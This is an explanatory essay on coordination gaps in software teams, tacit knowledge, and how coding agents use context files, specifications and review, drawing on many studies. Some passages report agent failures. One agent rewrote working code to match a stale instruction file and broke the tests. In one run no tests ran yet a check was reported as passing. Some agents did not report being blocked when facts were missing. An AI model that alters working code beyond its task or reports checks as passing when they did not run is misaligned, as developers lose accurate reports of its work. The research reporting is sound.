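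A smaller study suggests that how researchers count gaps also matters. *File-level socio-technical congruence and its relationship with bug proneness in OSS projects* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) compared congruence with missing developer links, a measure of how much coordination failed to happen. In five open-source projects, the missing links were more closely related to bugs. For example, a hypothetical file with 2 unmet requirements out of 4 and another with 50 out of 100 both have a congruence of 0.5, but the second has 25 times as many chances for a misunderstanding. The second file probably also has more developers and more code, so part of the stronger association may come from size.

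### Why the answers differ

Open-source developers may depend less on direct conversation than company developers do. According to the mirroring hypothesis, a modern relative of Conway's law, the ties between people in an organisation correspond to the technical dependencies in what they make. Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed the evidence in *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2016) and found more support for it within companies than in open collaborative projects. In open projects, people in different places often worked on closely connected parts of a design without matching organisational ties. They could do this because shared tools let everyone see the current design and act on it.

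This fits the silent coordination that Bolici and colleagues found in Fire and Gaim. A developer who can read every change, bug report and design discussion has less need to ask their authors. In a company, the reasons for a decision may have been given only in a meeting or be known only to a colleague, and a developer who doesn't know whom to ask can't find them.

The studies also measured congruence differently. Structural congruence, which is based on formal teams, was the only kind linked to fewer defects at both companies Cataldo and Herbsleb studied. Mauerer and colleagues measured only recorded communication, and open-source volunteers have no comparable division into teams. Their study is therefore a weak test of whether putting people who share dependencies on the same team prevents defects.

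The studies also measured different outcomes. A Vista binary counted as failure-prone because of failures after release, while a build at IBM failed when the code did not compile or a test did not pass. Ruth's change passed every test, so its build would have counted as a success by IBM's measure even though it broke Karel's page. Churn is ambiguous too, because developers change many lines both when they repair bad code and when they add a popular feature. Cataldo and Herbsleb found the most consistent benefits of congruence in the speed of work, which Mauerer and colleagues did not measure.

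Even counting bugs is difficult. One of the better automatic methods for finding bug fixes in a project's history had a precision of only 0.53 on the Linux kernel, so almost half of the changes it flagged were not bug fixes. Foucault and colleagues therefore classified the changes by hand. Misclassified changes make a weak association harder to detect, especially when the records of who communicated are incomplete.

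Mauerer and colleagues offer another explanation, that the earlier studies found real associations but gave too much importance to small ones. In one of Cataldo's analyses of how long work took, the coefficient for structural congruence was −0.05, compared with −0.4 for a request's priority. They are right to consider size as well as statistical significance, but the two variables have different units, so their coefficients do not directly show which matters more. A small effect would also not explain why the direction of the association kept changing in the open-source projects.

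### Three obstacles to a causal claim

Even a consistent association would not prove that gaps cause defects, because difficult code can produce both. Suppose a company has 50 easy files and 50 hard ones. An easy file has a 10% chance of containing a defect and a hard one has a 50% chance, however well the developers coordinate. Hard files need more people, so 40 of them have a coordination gap, compared with 10 of the easy ones. About 21 of the 50 files with gaps will contain a defect, compared with about 9 of the 50 without gaps, even though closing the gaps would not prevent any defects.

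Researchers try to avoid this error by comparing files of similar size, complexity and activity. These controls help, but none fully measures difficulty. A short piece of code that calculates interest across time zones may be much harder to get right than a long list of menu items. Controls can also hide a real effect. If adding people causes defects by creating more gaps, a regression that controls for the number of people will count some of the harm from those gaps as an effect of team size.

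Cause and effect can also run the other way, because developers talk more when something goes wrong. This makes communication look less helpful than it is, and may have affected the results for IBM's integration builds. The comments came before each build, so its failure could not have caused them, but earlier trouble with the same code could have. Mauerer and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing bugs in one period with communication in the next, and found almost no sign of it. But each period lasted three months, and people usually discuss a serious bug within days, so much of the discussion would have fallen in the same period as the bug.

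Ownership studies face a related problem. A buggy file attracts people who make a single repair, and each of them may then count as a minor contributor. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out of their ownership measures to avoid this. The results were very similar when they put the fixes back, so repairs are unlikely to explain the association in those products, although difficult code still could.

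A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems, but none of these researchers ran one. A company could list its coordination gaps each week, choose half of them at random, and tell the pair of developers in each chosen gap about each other's work. If their shared code later had fewer defects than the code around the other gaps, the extra coordination would be the likely cause. The test would need many pairs, because defects are uncommon and people who receive a warning may pass it on to colleagues in the comparison group. It would also show whether the warnings are worth the interruptions, which no study of past records can do.

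### How strong the case is for human teams

The evidence that the gap causes defects is strongest when developers can trace a particular failure to something one person did not tell another. Such cases are enough to show that this happens, without a statistical study, but a company can't use them to estimate what share of its defects begin that way.

There is also strong evidence from Windows, IBM and open-source projects that code changed by many people has more faults. The association often holds after controlling for the amount of code. Poor coordination probably explains part of this, along with inexperience and the difficulty of code that needs so many people. The evidence linking ownership to faults is moderate, because the link is consistent at Microsoft but ownership adds little to simpler measures in open-source projects.

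The evidence for the congruence score is mixed. Higher scores went with fewer defects at two companies but had no meaningful relationship with bugs in 25 open-source projects. At IBM, the direction of the association depended on the type of build. None of these studies shows that raising a team's score prevents defects. A manager therefore has little reason to set the team a congruence target, but still has good reason to make sure Ruth tells Karel when her function changes.

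## What team members know but have not written down

Ruth could find out that Karel's page calls her function by searching the library's code. But if the librarians have mentioned only to Ruth that they want a new rule about reserved books, Karel couldn't find that out by searching. Teams rely on a lot of tacit knowledge like this to keep their code consistent, including the reasons for a design, the team's habits, who knows about what, and what colleagues are currently doing. An agent can recover some of it by reading, but how much depends on the kind of knowledge.

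### Reasons, habits, experts and work in progress

Suppose Ruth's function reads the loan record from the database every time it runs, which looks wasteful. She wrote it that way because staff at the loan desk change due dates while readers are looking at them online, but she never wrote down that reason. An agent that Karel asks to speed up the page might keep a copy of the record instead. The page would be faster and every test would pass, but some readers would see an old due date.

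*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) treats this understanding as the main product of programming and the program's text as secondary. Naur called it a theory, borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, justify why it is built that way, and see how best to change it to meet a new demand.

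Naur's main example is a compiler that one group of programmers, A, had written and another, B, wanted to extend for a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, a lot of written design discussion, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, B still proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity, instead of using facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

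Habits are a second kind of tacit knowledge. The library's programmers might pass every date through one small function that adjusts for public holidays, although no document tells them to. A page that skips this function works on most days. Allamanis and colleagues argued in 2014 that such conventions emerge as a codebase grows, and that a programmer needs a view of the whole codebase to infer them. An agent can search all the files, so it should be able to find a habit that the code follows consistently. But if half the files do something one way and half another, the code may not show which habit the team is giving up.

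People also need to know who knows what. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner named this transactive memory. Each member of a group remembers different things, and also whom to ask about the rest. In a 1991 experiment, Wegner, Erber and Raymond gave memory tasks to dating couples and to pairs of strangers. Couples remembered more than strangers when the pairs could divide the material themselves, but less when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember. The couples apparently already had their own way of dividing the material, and the assigned one interfered with it. On the library's team, Karel may not know why the reminder letters fail every January, but he knows that Olga, who used to run the print room, can explain it. Olga has never edited the code, so her name doesn't appear in its history.

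Knowledge of who is working on what goes out of date fastest. If Ruth has spent two days rewriting the loan records on her own computer, anyone who starts fixing a bug in the old version is wasting their time. *The Secret Life of Bugs* (Aranda and Venolia, 2009) describes a similar case at Microsoft, where a tester and a developer in different groups independently found the same bug, and the developer wrote a fix without knowing that somebody had already recorded it.

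### How much the records leave out

*Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams* (Faraj and Sproull, 2000) measured expertise coordination in 69 software teams, meaning how well members knew where expertise was, knew where the team needed it, and applied it. Expertise coordination was strongly related to team performance, and the relationship remained significant after accounting for the expertise present on the team, the team's other characteristics, and formal management of the work. Having an expert on the team was therefore not enough if colleagues didn't know when to involve that person. The study was cross-sectional, so it can't show whether good coordination improved performance or whether successful teams found it easier to coordinate.

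*Team Knowledge and Coordination in Geographically Distributed Software Development* (Espinosa, Slaughter and colleagues, 2007), a field study, found that distance made coordination harder. Shared knowledge of the team and awareness of who was present reduced the difficulty. Among people at the same site, shared knowledge of the task mattered more.

Neither study shows how much of this knowledge a careful reader could get from a company's records. Aranda and Venolia's study comes closer. They chose ten recently closed bugs from Microsoft product divisions, nine of them at random, and reconstructed the history of each. They began with the entry in the bug database, then added email and other electronic records, then read everything closely for connections that automatic analysis had missed. Finally they interviewed 26 people who had been involved. At each stage they counted the events they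 knew about, such as a message, a meeting or a change of status. The totals for all ten bugs are:

| Evidence used | Events found | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|
| Bug record, analysed automatically | 103 | 17% |
| Email and other electronic records added, analysed automatically | 315 | 51% |
| The same records, read closely by a person | 519 | 84% |
| Interviews added | 617 | 100% |

Three complicated bugs account for 499 of the 617 events, so the percentages mostly describe those bugs. Still, close reading recovered far more than the bug record contained. In 2009 Aranda and Venolia considered such reading well beyond automation. An agent today could do much of it if the company gave it access to email, chat and meeting notes.

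In the ten cases Aranda and Venolia studied, the bug records were always incomplete, and in seven they were wrong or misleading. Even a history built from every electronic trace omitted important details in all but one case. The "why" questions were the hardest to answer without the people involved. The researchers could not tell from the records why a tester had reported a bug she suspected was a false alarm, or why a group had decided to leave another bug unfixed. Records could also make the wrong people look important. For one bug, a close reading of the records pointed to 15 people, but interviews reduced the number to 9.

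Aranda and Venolia then sent a survey to 1,500 Microsoft employees and received 110 replies, each about the last bug the person had helped to resolve. The listed owner had driven the work on only 34% of the bugs and had nothing to do with it on 11%. For 26% of the bugs, the root cause in the record was missing, incomplete or inaccurate. The response rate was 7.3%, so these figures are rough, but they agree with the case studies. An agent that looks up a bug's owner to find an expert will often pick the wrong person.

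An agent that can read only the code repository has even less information. Aranda and Venolia consider source code repositories worse records of coordination than bug databases and email, because testers, program managers and users take part without changing code. They also suggest that the problem may be smaller in open-source projects, where people communicate mostly in writing and in public. Most research on coding agents is based on such projects, so it may understate what agents miss inside companies.

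### What reviewers tell agents

Code review provides some evidence of the knowledge agents lack, because reviewers often supply it in writing. *Behind Agentic Pull Requests* (Khelifi, Ouni and Khemaja, 2026) compared human interventions in agents' and people's pull requests from the AIDev dataset. People intervened in 52% of the agents' pull requests and 84% of those by other people. Agents' pull requests took longer and involved more code changes when people intervened.

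The researchers sorted the interventions on agents' pull requests into 42 actions in four groups. Guidance made up 58% of interventions and mostly restricted what the agent did or enforced project conventions, though it also included explaining the project's context. Decisions about the pull request made up 21%, direct changes to the code 17%, and operational steps about 4%. Reviewers therefore told agents how the project does things more often than they repaired the code themselves.

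The lower rate of intervention doesn't show that agents needed less help. Reviewers may have paid less attention to their work, or the launcher may already have corrected it. Corrections that a launcher makes before opening a pull request don't appear in it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers surveyed said that they watched an agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 54% cited a wrong or overcomplicated approach and 51% said that the agent had changed more than they asked.

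In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) measured a narrower kind of help, review comments that name existing code outside the change. In the project cybersemics/em, an agent changed one file, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent had not touched. The agent could have found it, but somebody who knew the project could tell at once that it was the right one.

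Farrag's program looked up the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests from 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the change. To estimate how many matches were coincidences, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, where 1.1% to 1.4% of the comments matched. In a check of 600 comments, about 82% of the references the program reported on agents' pull requests were correct, and it found about 59% of the real ones. Correcting for the wrong and missed references raises the share of comments that name such code to roughly 9%.

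The odds that a comment named outside code rose by about 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository, with most of the rise between small and mid-sized repositories. Farrag had expected a steeper rise for agents, reasoning that an agent sees less of a large project than the people who work there. Human pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar rise. The rise was slightly steeper for agents in the main test, but there was no detectable difference when agents and humans were compared within the same repository and month.

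A difference between agents and people would be hard to find in this sample. Developers opened more than half of the agents' pull requests, weighted by comments, under their own accounts and may have told the agent what it needed to know, and some of the "human" pull requests may contain unmarked agent work. Pointers to outside code are not always evidence of insider knowledge, since project members named such code no more often than other reviewers did. Although the study is good evidence that reviewers direct agents to code the agents overlooked, it is weak evidence that agents overlook more than people do.

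### Rejected without a reason

Rejected pull requests might be a better place to look for missing knowledge. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. They removed those without human comments, leaving 9,799, and inspected 717 by hand. Two people independently classified each one.

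Of the 353 rejected pull requests in this sample, 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, meaning that a check or test failed or a reviewer commented that the change did not work. Another 31.2% had a workflow reason, such as a duplicate, a change that someone else's work had replaced, or a long period of inactivity. The researchers found no stated reason or other clear evidence for the remaining 33.1%.

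Some of the workflow cases are coordination failures, although Peralta and colleagues count them all as non-agentic. Their classification is fair if the question is whether the agent can write working code. But an agent that fixes a bug a colleague fixed yesterday can write good code and still waste a reviewer's time, because it lacked information about the colleague's work. The published categories don't show how many of the 110 workflow cases were like this.

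Of the 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% also needed explicit help from reviewers. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 7.7%, a reviewer added commits before the merge. Reviewers usually dealt with missing tests, the configuration of automatic checks, or the repository's conventions rather than the main function of the code. In 79.1%, there was no visible feedback that led to a revision, and the evidence for the other 5.5% was unclear.

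Reviewers were involved in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot but 1 of 167 from Codex. Peralta and colleagues connect this difference to the repositories, some of which have stricter checks and a habit of repeated review. It probably also depends on where people correct each agent. They correct Copilot in public, under its own pull requests, whereas the person who launches Codex can correct it before anyone else sees the change. A Codex pull request that merges without comment may therefore have needed as much unwritten knowledge as one from Copilot.

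Reviewers also often reject people's work without giving a reason. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. Reviewers gave no reason for 69.0% of the agents' pull requests and 62.4% of the people's. Both shares are about twice what Peralta and colleagues found, partly because Nakashima and colleagues included pull requests without comments and relied on the discussion to identify reasons. Under either estimate, many contributors are not told why their change was rejected.

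The stated reasons for rejecting pull requests don't suggest that agents were especially ignorant of their teams. A different solution had replaced 15.6% of the rejected human pull requests and 9.2% of the agents'. Reviewers objected to the design of 5.5% of the human ones (six pull requests) and 0.9% of the agents' (five). These percentages are based on few cases, and the majority of rejections, which had no stated reason, could have a different mix of reasons. In two cases, both involving Copilot, the agent could not reach information it needed, such as private data or another repository.

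Other studies give more weight to missing context. Watanabe and colleagues, in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), examined 92 rejected pull requests by Claude Code. According to a summary by Nakashima and colleagues, most were rejected because of the project's context, such as a preference for another solution, rather than flaws in the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that many of the rejected bug fixes took an approach the project considered wrong. Agents also submitted many fixes for low-priority problems, and people still had to review and test those fixes. A team usually knows which bugs it has decided not to fix, but it may not have marked them.

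All of these studies describe agents from 2025. Newer models make fewer coding errors, but they still can't read decisions that nobody recorded.

### The comparison with a new colleague

A person new to the library's team doesn't know about the holiday function or Olga either. Nakashima and colleagues review research that found the same kinds of trouble among human contributors before coding agents existed. Gousios and colleagues analysed 350 pull requests that projects had closed without merging and found that coordination and communication problems mattered more than defects in the code. In a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues, duplicated work and a poor fit with the project's goals were common reasons for closing pull requests. Anyone who attributes these failures to agents needs to show that agents have them more often than people who are equally new.

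Agents have an advantage over human newcomers in using written information. Before its first edit, an agent can search every file, read the commit messages for the code it plans to change, and compare how the team solved similar problems. Few people do this in their first week. In Naur's compiler case, Group B's worst proposals ignored facilities that the documentation described at length. A faster and more thorough reader might have avoided that mistake.

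This weakens Naur's strongest claim, that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". His examples show that it was hard for skilled people. He supports the claim by arguing that programmers recognise similarities between situations, much as people recognise faces, and that no one can reduce these similarities to rules. But language models learn from examples and don't need anyone to state the rules, so his argument doesn't show that an agent can't acquire this skill. Naur's other point, that the theory includes how the program relates to the world outside it, holds up better. An agent can't infer what the librarians said this morning from the loan function, however well it reads.

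Naur thought a newcomer could acquire the theory by working closely with people who already had it, and that such handovers kept a program alive. After a few months, the new colleague knows about the holiday function and can explain it to the next one. An agent, however, starts each session without the corrections from the last one unless someone, or the agent's own software, has saved them. Some products now keep notes between sessions, and teams can put lessons in a context file, but somebody has to keep those notes correct.

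A difference in memory can produce a lot of extra work. Suppose a team has 20 unwritten conventions, and each comes up in one of every five tasks, or about 10 times over 50 tasks. A newcomer who breaks each convention once and then remembers it needs 20 corrections, while an agent that remembers nothing and breaks them every time needs about 200. Real agents will infer some of the conventions from the code, and real people forget, so the gap should be smaller. But a study that counts corrections per pull request over a short period could miss the gap.

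*Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap* (Rani, Berntsson Svensson and Feldt, 2025) reports interviews with ten practitioners, who saw the gap between AI systems and human colleagues as a practical problem more than an emotional one. They didn't expect an AI system to have a human colleague's social skills, but they found it lacking in the ability to negotiate responsibilities, adapt to the situation and sustain a working partnership. Ten interviews can't show how common these views are, and most participants had used such tools for only one to three years.

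A newcomer who doesn't know about the January letters can also ask Karel, who will refer the newcomer to Olga. Next time, the newcomer will go straight to her. An agent can ask questions too, but it has to know whom to ask, and benchmarks rarely test whether it does. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually require the agent to finish alone, whereas developers on real projects comment on its work and ask for a different design.

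The person who launches an agent can answer some of its questions in advance. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) found that Copilot's pull requests were more likely to be merged when the issue was short and well scoped and gave guidance on the solution, the cause of the problem and the relevant context. This is a correlation, and people may write clearer issues for easier problems. Pull requests were less likely to be merged when the issue referred to outside material, perhaps because Copilot could not open it or because the tasks were harder. The launcher also has to know the answers. A long-standing team member can pass on a lot, but an outsider who uses an agent on an unfamiliar open-source project has no more tacit knowledge than the agent does.

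The hardest part is noticing that something is missing. Karel's agent has no reason to ask about reserved books, because renewal returns a date in the code, the tests and the issue. A new colleague at the next desk might not ask either, but could overhear Ruth talking to the librarians. Aranda and Venolia saw people at Microsoft get useful information this way, through informal visits to nearby offices and from people outside the group discussing a bug. An agent receives only what someone sends to its session or what it decides to look for. It could ask before every task whether anybody is planning a related change. That would bring up the reserved books, but on most days the answer would be no, and people might stop reading the question.

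The surrounding project may matter more for agents than for people. Russo compared how smoothly agents' and people's pull requests moved towards a merge in the same repositories. Differences between repositories accounted for more of the variation among agents' pull requests than among people's, and the size and age of the code explained little of this. Unwritten knowledge is one possible reason, but so are strict automatic checks and the kinds of task each project gives to agents.

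A direct test would compare agents with people new to the same repository and follow both long enough to see who stops needing the same correction. Farrag proposes both the comparison and the longer follow-up as future work.

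## Instruction files and specifications as a substitute

Teams that keep giving agents the same correction can write it down for later sessions, usually in a context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. This file sits in the repository and contains project information and rules for agents. Ruth could add a line requiring every due date to go through the holiday function, and Karel's agent would receive it before opening any code.

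Some teams also write specifications before coding starts, and some agents keep notes between sessions. Researchers have also proposed sending the reasons for each proposed change along with it. Like instruction files, all of these can go out of date.

| | Who writes it | When an agent reads it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context file | Developers, or an agent that they ask to generate one | At the start of every session | The code changes and nobody edits the file |
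| Specification | Usually an agent, with a developer correcting the draft | Before and during work on a feature | Later changes alter what the feature does |
| Memory | The agent or its software | In later sessions | The team changes its mind but the note remains |
| Package of reasons | The contributor's agent, with the contributor confirming it | When the project decides to build the change | A later decision overturns the reasons |

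### What context files change

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents did on the same tasks with and without a context file. The tasks were 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark based on issues in popular Python projects, and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had added context files. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. An agent succeeded if its change passed all the tests.

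| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by an agent | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated by an agent | New tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | about +19% |

None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, although developers' files did significantly better than generated ones in a direct comparison. Costs rose because agents with a context file ran more tests and read more files. They also followed the file's instructions closely, using the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Overviews of the project's layout did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

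The new tasks left little for a context file to add. The researchers had a language model rewrite each task description to include the expected behaviour, which removed much of the vagueness that a team's unwritten knowledge would normally resolve. They also aimed for tests that accept any working solution, so an agent could ignore the project's conventions and still pass.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same with newer models. Claude Code passed the tests in 24 of 45 runs without the project's context file and 25 of 45 with it. Codex passed in 30 of 51 without it and 29 of 51 with it. The study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates it had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

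After examining the near misses, Khatri concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than facts about the project. In one example, the agent retried a request after its login token failed, while the accepted solution renewed the token in advance. That example is debatable, because a team could have written down its preference for renewing tokens in advance.

Other tests were more favourable. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) summarises a study in which Lulla and colleagues ran an agent on 124 pull requests and found that it typically took less time and produced less output with an AGENTS.md file. Shepard and Albrecht refined context files by testing them on artificial bugs, and the refined files helped agents complete more tasks. A warning about slow tests may be one way a context file saves time. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that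 the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code finished almost a quarter faster with it, though this is based on only five tasks.

The benefits were clearest when researchers controlled what the models knew. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked models to update code for four invented libraries. Without the rules or the source code, the models completed none of 154 attempts. With both in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 of the 12 requirements.

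In another experiment, agents chose between conventions, such as storing money as whole cents or as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. They always chose the better convention when a written standard asked for it, but only 33% of the time when they could learn only from the existing code. A context file therefore seems most useful for facts and preferences that an agent would not get from the code, such as Ruth's line about the holiday function, and less useful for a list of folders.

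### When the file is wrong

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked claims in 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects. Of 41,090 mentions of files and folders, their program could not find the targets of 5.3%. After reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that only 2.2% were real errors, similar to the 3.5% in the projects' README files. When a correctly mentioned path later disappeared, developers or their agents removed or corrected the mention in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit. The study followed mentions for a median of only 1.7 months, so it can't show how accurate the files are after several years.

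In an earlier check, Treude and Baltes flagged possibly outdated references in 23.0% of 356 repositories. That figure is higher partly because it counts every repository with at least one suspect reference.

Rules about dependencies were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian found 184 that a program could check, such as a ban on one part of the system importing code from another. The code already violated 33 of them (18%) when they were written. This is probably an underestimate, since the researchers sampled 40 of the rules that seemed to hold and found that the checker had missed violations of 5. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file. Some of these rules were goals. For example, one project was removing Material UI, a library of interface components, and banned imports of it while the code still contained 132 such imports.

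A context file may still contain an instruction to report status messages with Python's print function after the developers have moved every module to a logging library. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects with conflicts like this and had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex also changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those rewrites broke the project's original tests. In one project, the file specified text constants where the code used a type called Column. Codex replaced the type, so the tests could no longer import it.

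Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The agent's software presents the context file as an instruction and code as tool output. AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that hostile text on a web page can't take control of an agent. To test this explanation, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code precedence over documentation. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and every run passed its tests.

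In these projects, however, the file was always the outdated source. The same sentence could do harm in the project that is removing Material UI, because an agent would see 132 existing imports and might add another. Agents can't tell from the conflict alone whether the team wants to keep the convention in the file or the one in the code. Ghimire and Damian suggest that such rules include the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

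An outdated command can waste an agent's effort without making the result worse. The context file of pyflow, a code analysis program, listed a command for running some of its tests. In July 2026 the developers moved those tests but didn't update the command. Mehtiyev and colleagues planted bugs and asked agents to fix them. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the old command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests, but the system reported success because of how the agent had shortened the output. Sonnet needed about two extra steps per run. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none corrected the context file.

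The best way to repair a faulty statement in an instruction file depends on the kind of statement. Deleting the pyflow command did not reduce the number of steps Sonnet took, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. Deleting a bad convention helps more. In Mohammadi's experiment, agents chose the better convention 33% of the time when there was no written standard, but never when a standard specified the worse one.

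### Notes kept between sessions

An agent's software may save notes from one session for use in the next. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) gives progress files and session summaries as examples. The agent produces these notes as it works, so they take the team little effort.

It is less clear how much agents forget within a session. Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent 16 rules once, then assigned it up to 96 unrelated tasks. In seven trials, the agent kept every rule throughout. Ghimire and Damian, however, cite work by McMillan in which agents followed instructions less well as a session went on.

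Notes may still be a poor way to share knowledge across a team. If Karel's agent saves a note about the holiday function on Karel's computer, Ruth's agent won't receive it, and nobody will review it for mistakes. Karel could solve both problems by moving the note into the repository, but then somebody would have to maintain it as part of a context file. Neither Díaz's team nor Mohammadi's tested whether saved notes reduce the number of corrections a whole team has to make.

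### Agreeing on a specification first

In spec-driven development, a team writes down what a change should do before an agent codes it, and treats that specification as the authority. Díaz and colleagues distinguish the lasting rules of a system from the specification of one feature. Technical leads usually own the rules and often keep them in context files. The developer responsible for the feature owns its specification and archives it after delivery.

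They argue that agents tend to answer vague requests with plausible code that nobody wanted. A specification narrows what counts as a correct answer. It also gives agents working in parallel something to share besides the code they are all changing, and it lets reviewers look for evidence that the result matches what the team agreed. For the library, the specification might state that renewal returns a new due date, or no date if another reader has reserved the book. Karel's agent would then have handled a missing date, if Ruth had known about the new rule in time and thought to mention it.

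Díaz and colleagues base this argument largely on practitioners' reports and do not present it as a validated theory. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied actual practice through 21 interviews and 266 active repositories. Agents drafted most specifications from developers' descriptions of what they wanted. Most developers who used agents for drafting read the drafts only in part or had other agents review them. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. People may have discussed the specifications elsewhere, but a document written by one developer and an agent can easily leave out what a colleague knows.

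Specifications that describe the code in detail are more likely to go out of date, and 77.6% of the specifications in the repositories contained such detail. Most files (81.5%) had only one recorded commit. Many were records of finished changes, which nobody needs to update, but an agent could mistake one for a current description.

Most interviewees thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. In a few organisations, developers also exchanged specifications with people in other roles, such as product owners, and some interviewees reported a better shared understanding.

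Researchers have tested parts of the approach. In *Spec Kit Agents* (2026), agents consulted the repository while preparing specifications and checked their work against it. Over 128 runs on 32 features, this raised quality scores given by a language model by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. In *SpecFirst* (2026), agents that wrote a specification first produced programs 7–29% larger than those of agents that started coding directly. The researchers interpret the larger size as a sign of more complete work. These agents built programs from scratch, so they had no existing team's assumptions to violate.

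The evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the third of repositories with the best specifications and 20.4% in the third with the worst. The median number of contributors was also four times as high in the best third, so specifications alone may not explain the difference in bug fixes. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that first reviews in four projects found a blocking problem in 15 of 20 artefacts. This suggests that early drafts need checking, but it does not show how many faults the checks prevented.

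### Sending the reasons with a change

A specification sets out what a team wants before anyone writes the code. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes a way to use what a contributor learns while writing the code. Finished code doesn't show which designs the contributor rejected or why, and much of this reasoning happens in conversation with an agent. Zhang and Sun cite Baumann and colleagues' study of roughly 6,000 coding sessions, in which users pushed back against the agent's output in 44% of turns.

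In their proposal, an outside contributor builds and tests a change with an agent, which then condenses the code, test results and conversation into a package that describes the need, the expected behaviour, the constraints, the evidence and any open questions. The contributor confirms the package, and the project's maintainers decide whether they want the change. If they do, the project's own agent writes new code from the package, so the maintainers can accept the idea without accepting the contributor's code. They review the new code as usual.

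This adds several steps, which Zhang and Sun think would be too much for small fixes. Contributors also do extra work and may not write the final code, so the proposal includes separate credit for the package.

The only test so far is a small pilot in which Zhang and Sun made packages from seven merged pull requests and scored them themselves. All seven packages linked their claims to evidence, while none of the ordinary summaries did. Zhang and Sun judged that six of the packages contained enough information to implement the change. No maintainers took part, so the pilot can't show whether packages save reviewers time.

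The packages were weakest on constraints specific to the project. This is a serious gap when a team's knowledge is unwritten, because a contributor who has never heard of the holiday function can't include it in a package. The project's own agent would still have to learn about it from the code or a context file.

### Rules that nobody knew to write

All of these methods work only if someone realises that a fact is worth writing down. Until an agent tried to speed up the page by keeping a copy of the loan record, Ruth saw no need to explain why her function always reads the database.

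Software can find some unwritten rules before anyone violates them. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that infers conventions from a repository and checks them against the code before an agent starts a task. Each rule specifies the required behaviour, the files it covers, when it applies and any exceptions. A system like this could detect that the library's code always adjusts due dates for holidays and that Ruth's function always reads the database. But it couldn't infer from the code that the function does so because of staff at the loan desk.

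Agents could also stop and ask when they lack a fact, but many don't. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact that a task required, agents reported that they were blocked in 17 of 46 trials. Claude Opus did so every time, and GPT-5 in Codex never did. Something was visibly missing in those trials, whereas an agent that decides to copy the loan record has no clue that it lacks a fact.

One reply is that a team needs to catch each mistake only once, because the agent can then turn the correction into a rule. In the earlier example of 20 conventions that each come up 10 times, an agent that remembered nothing needed about 200 corrections. If every first correction became a rule that the agent followed nine times out of ten, it would need 38, the first 20 plus a tenth of the remaining 180.

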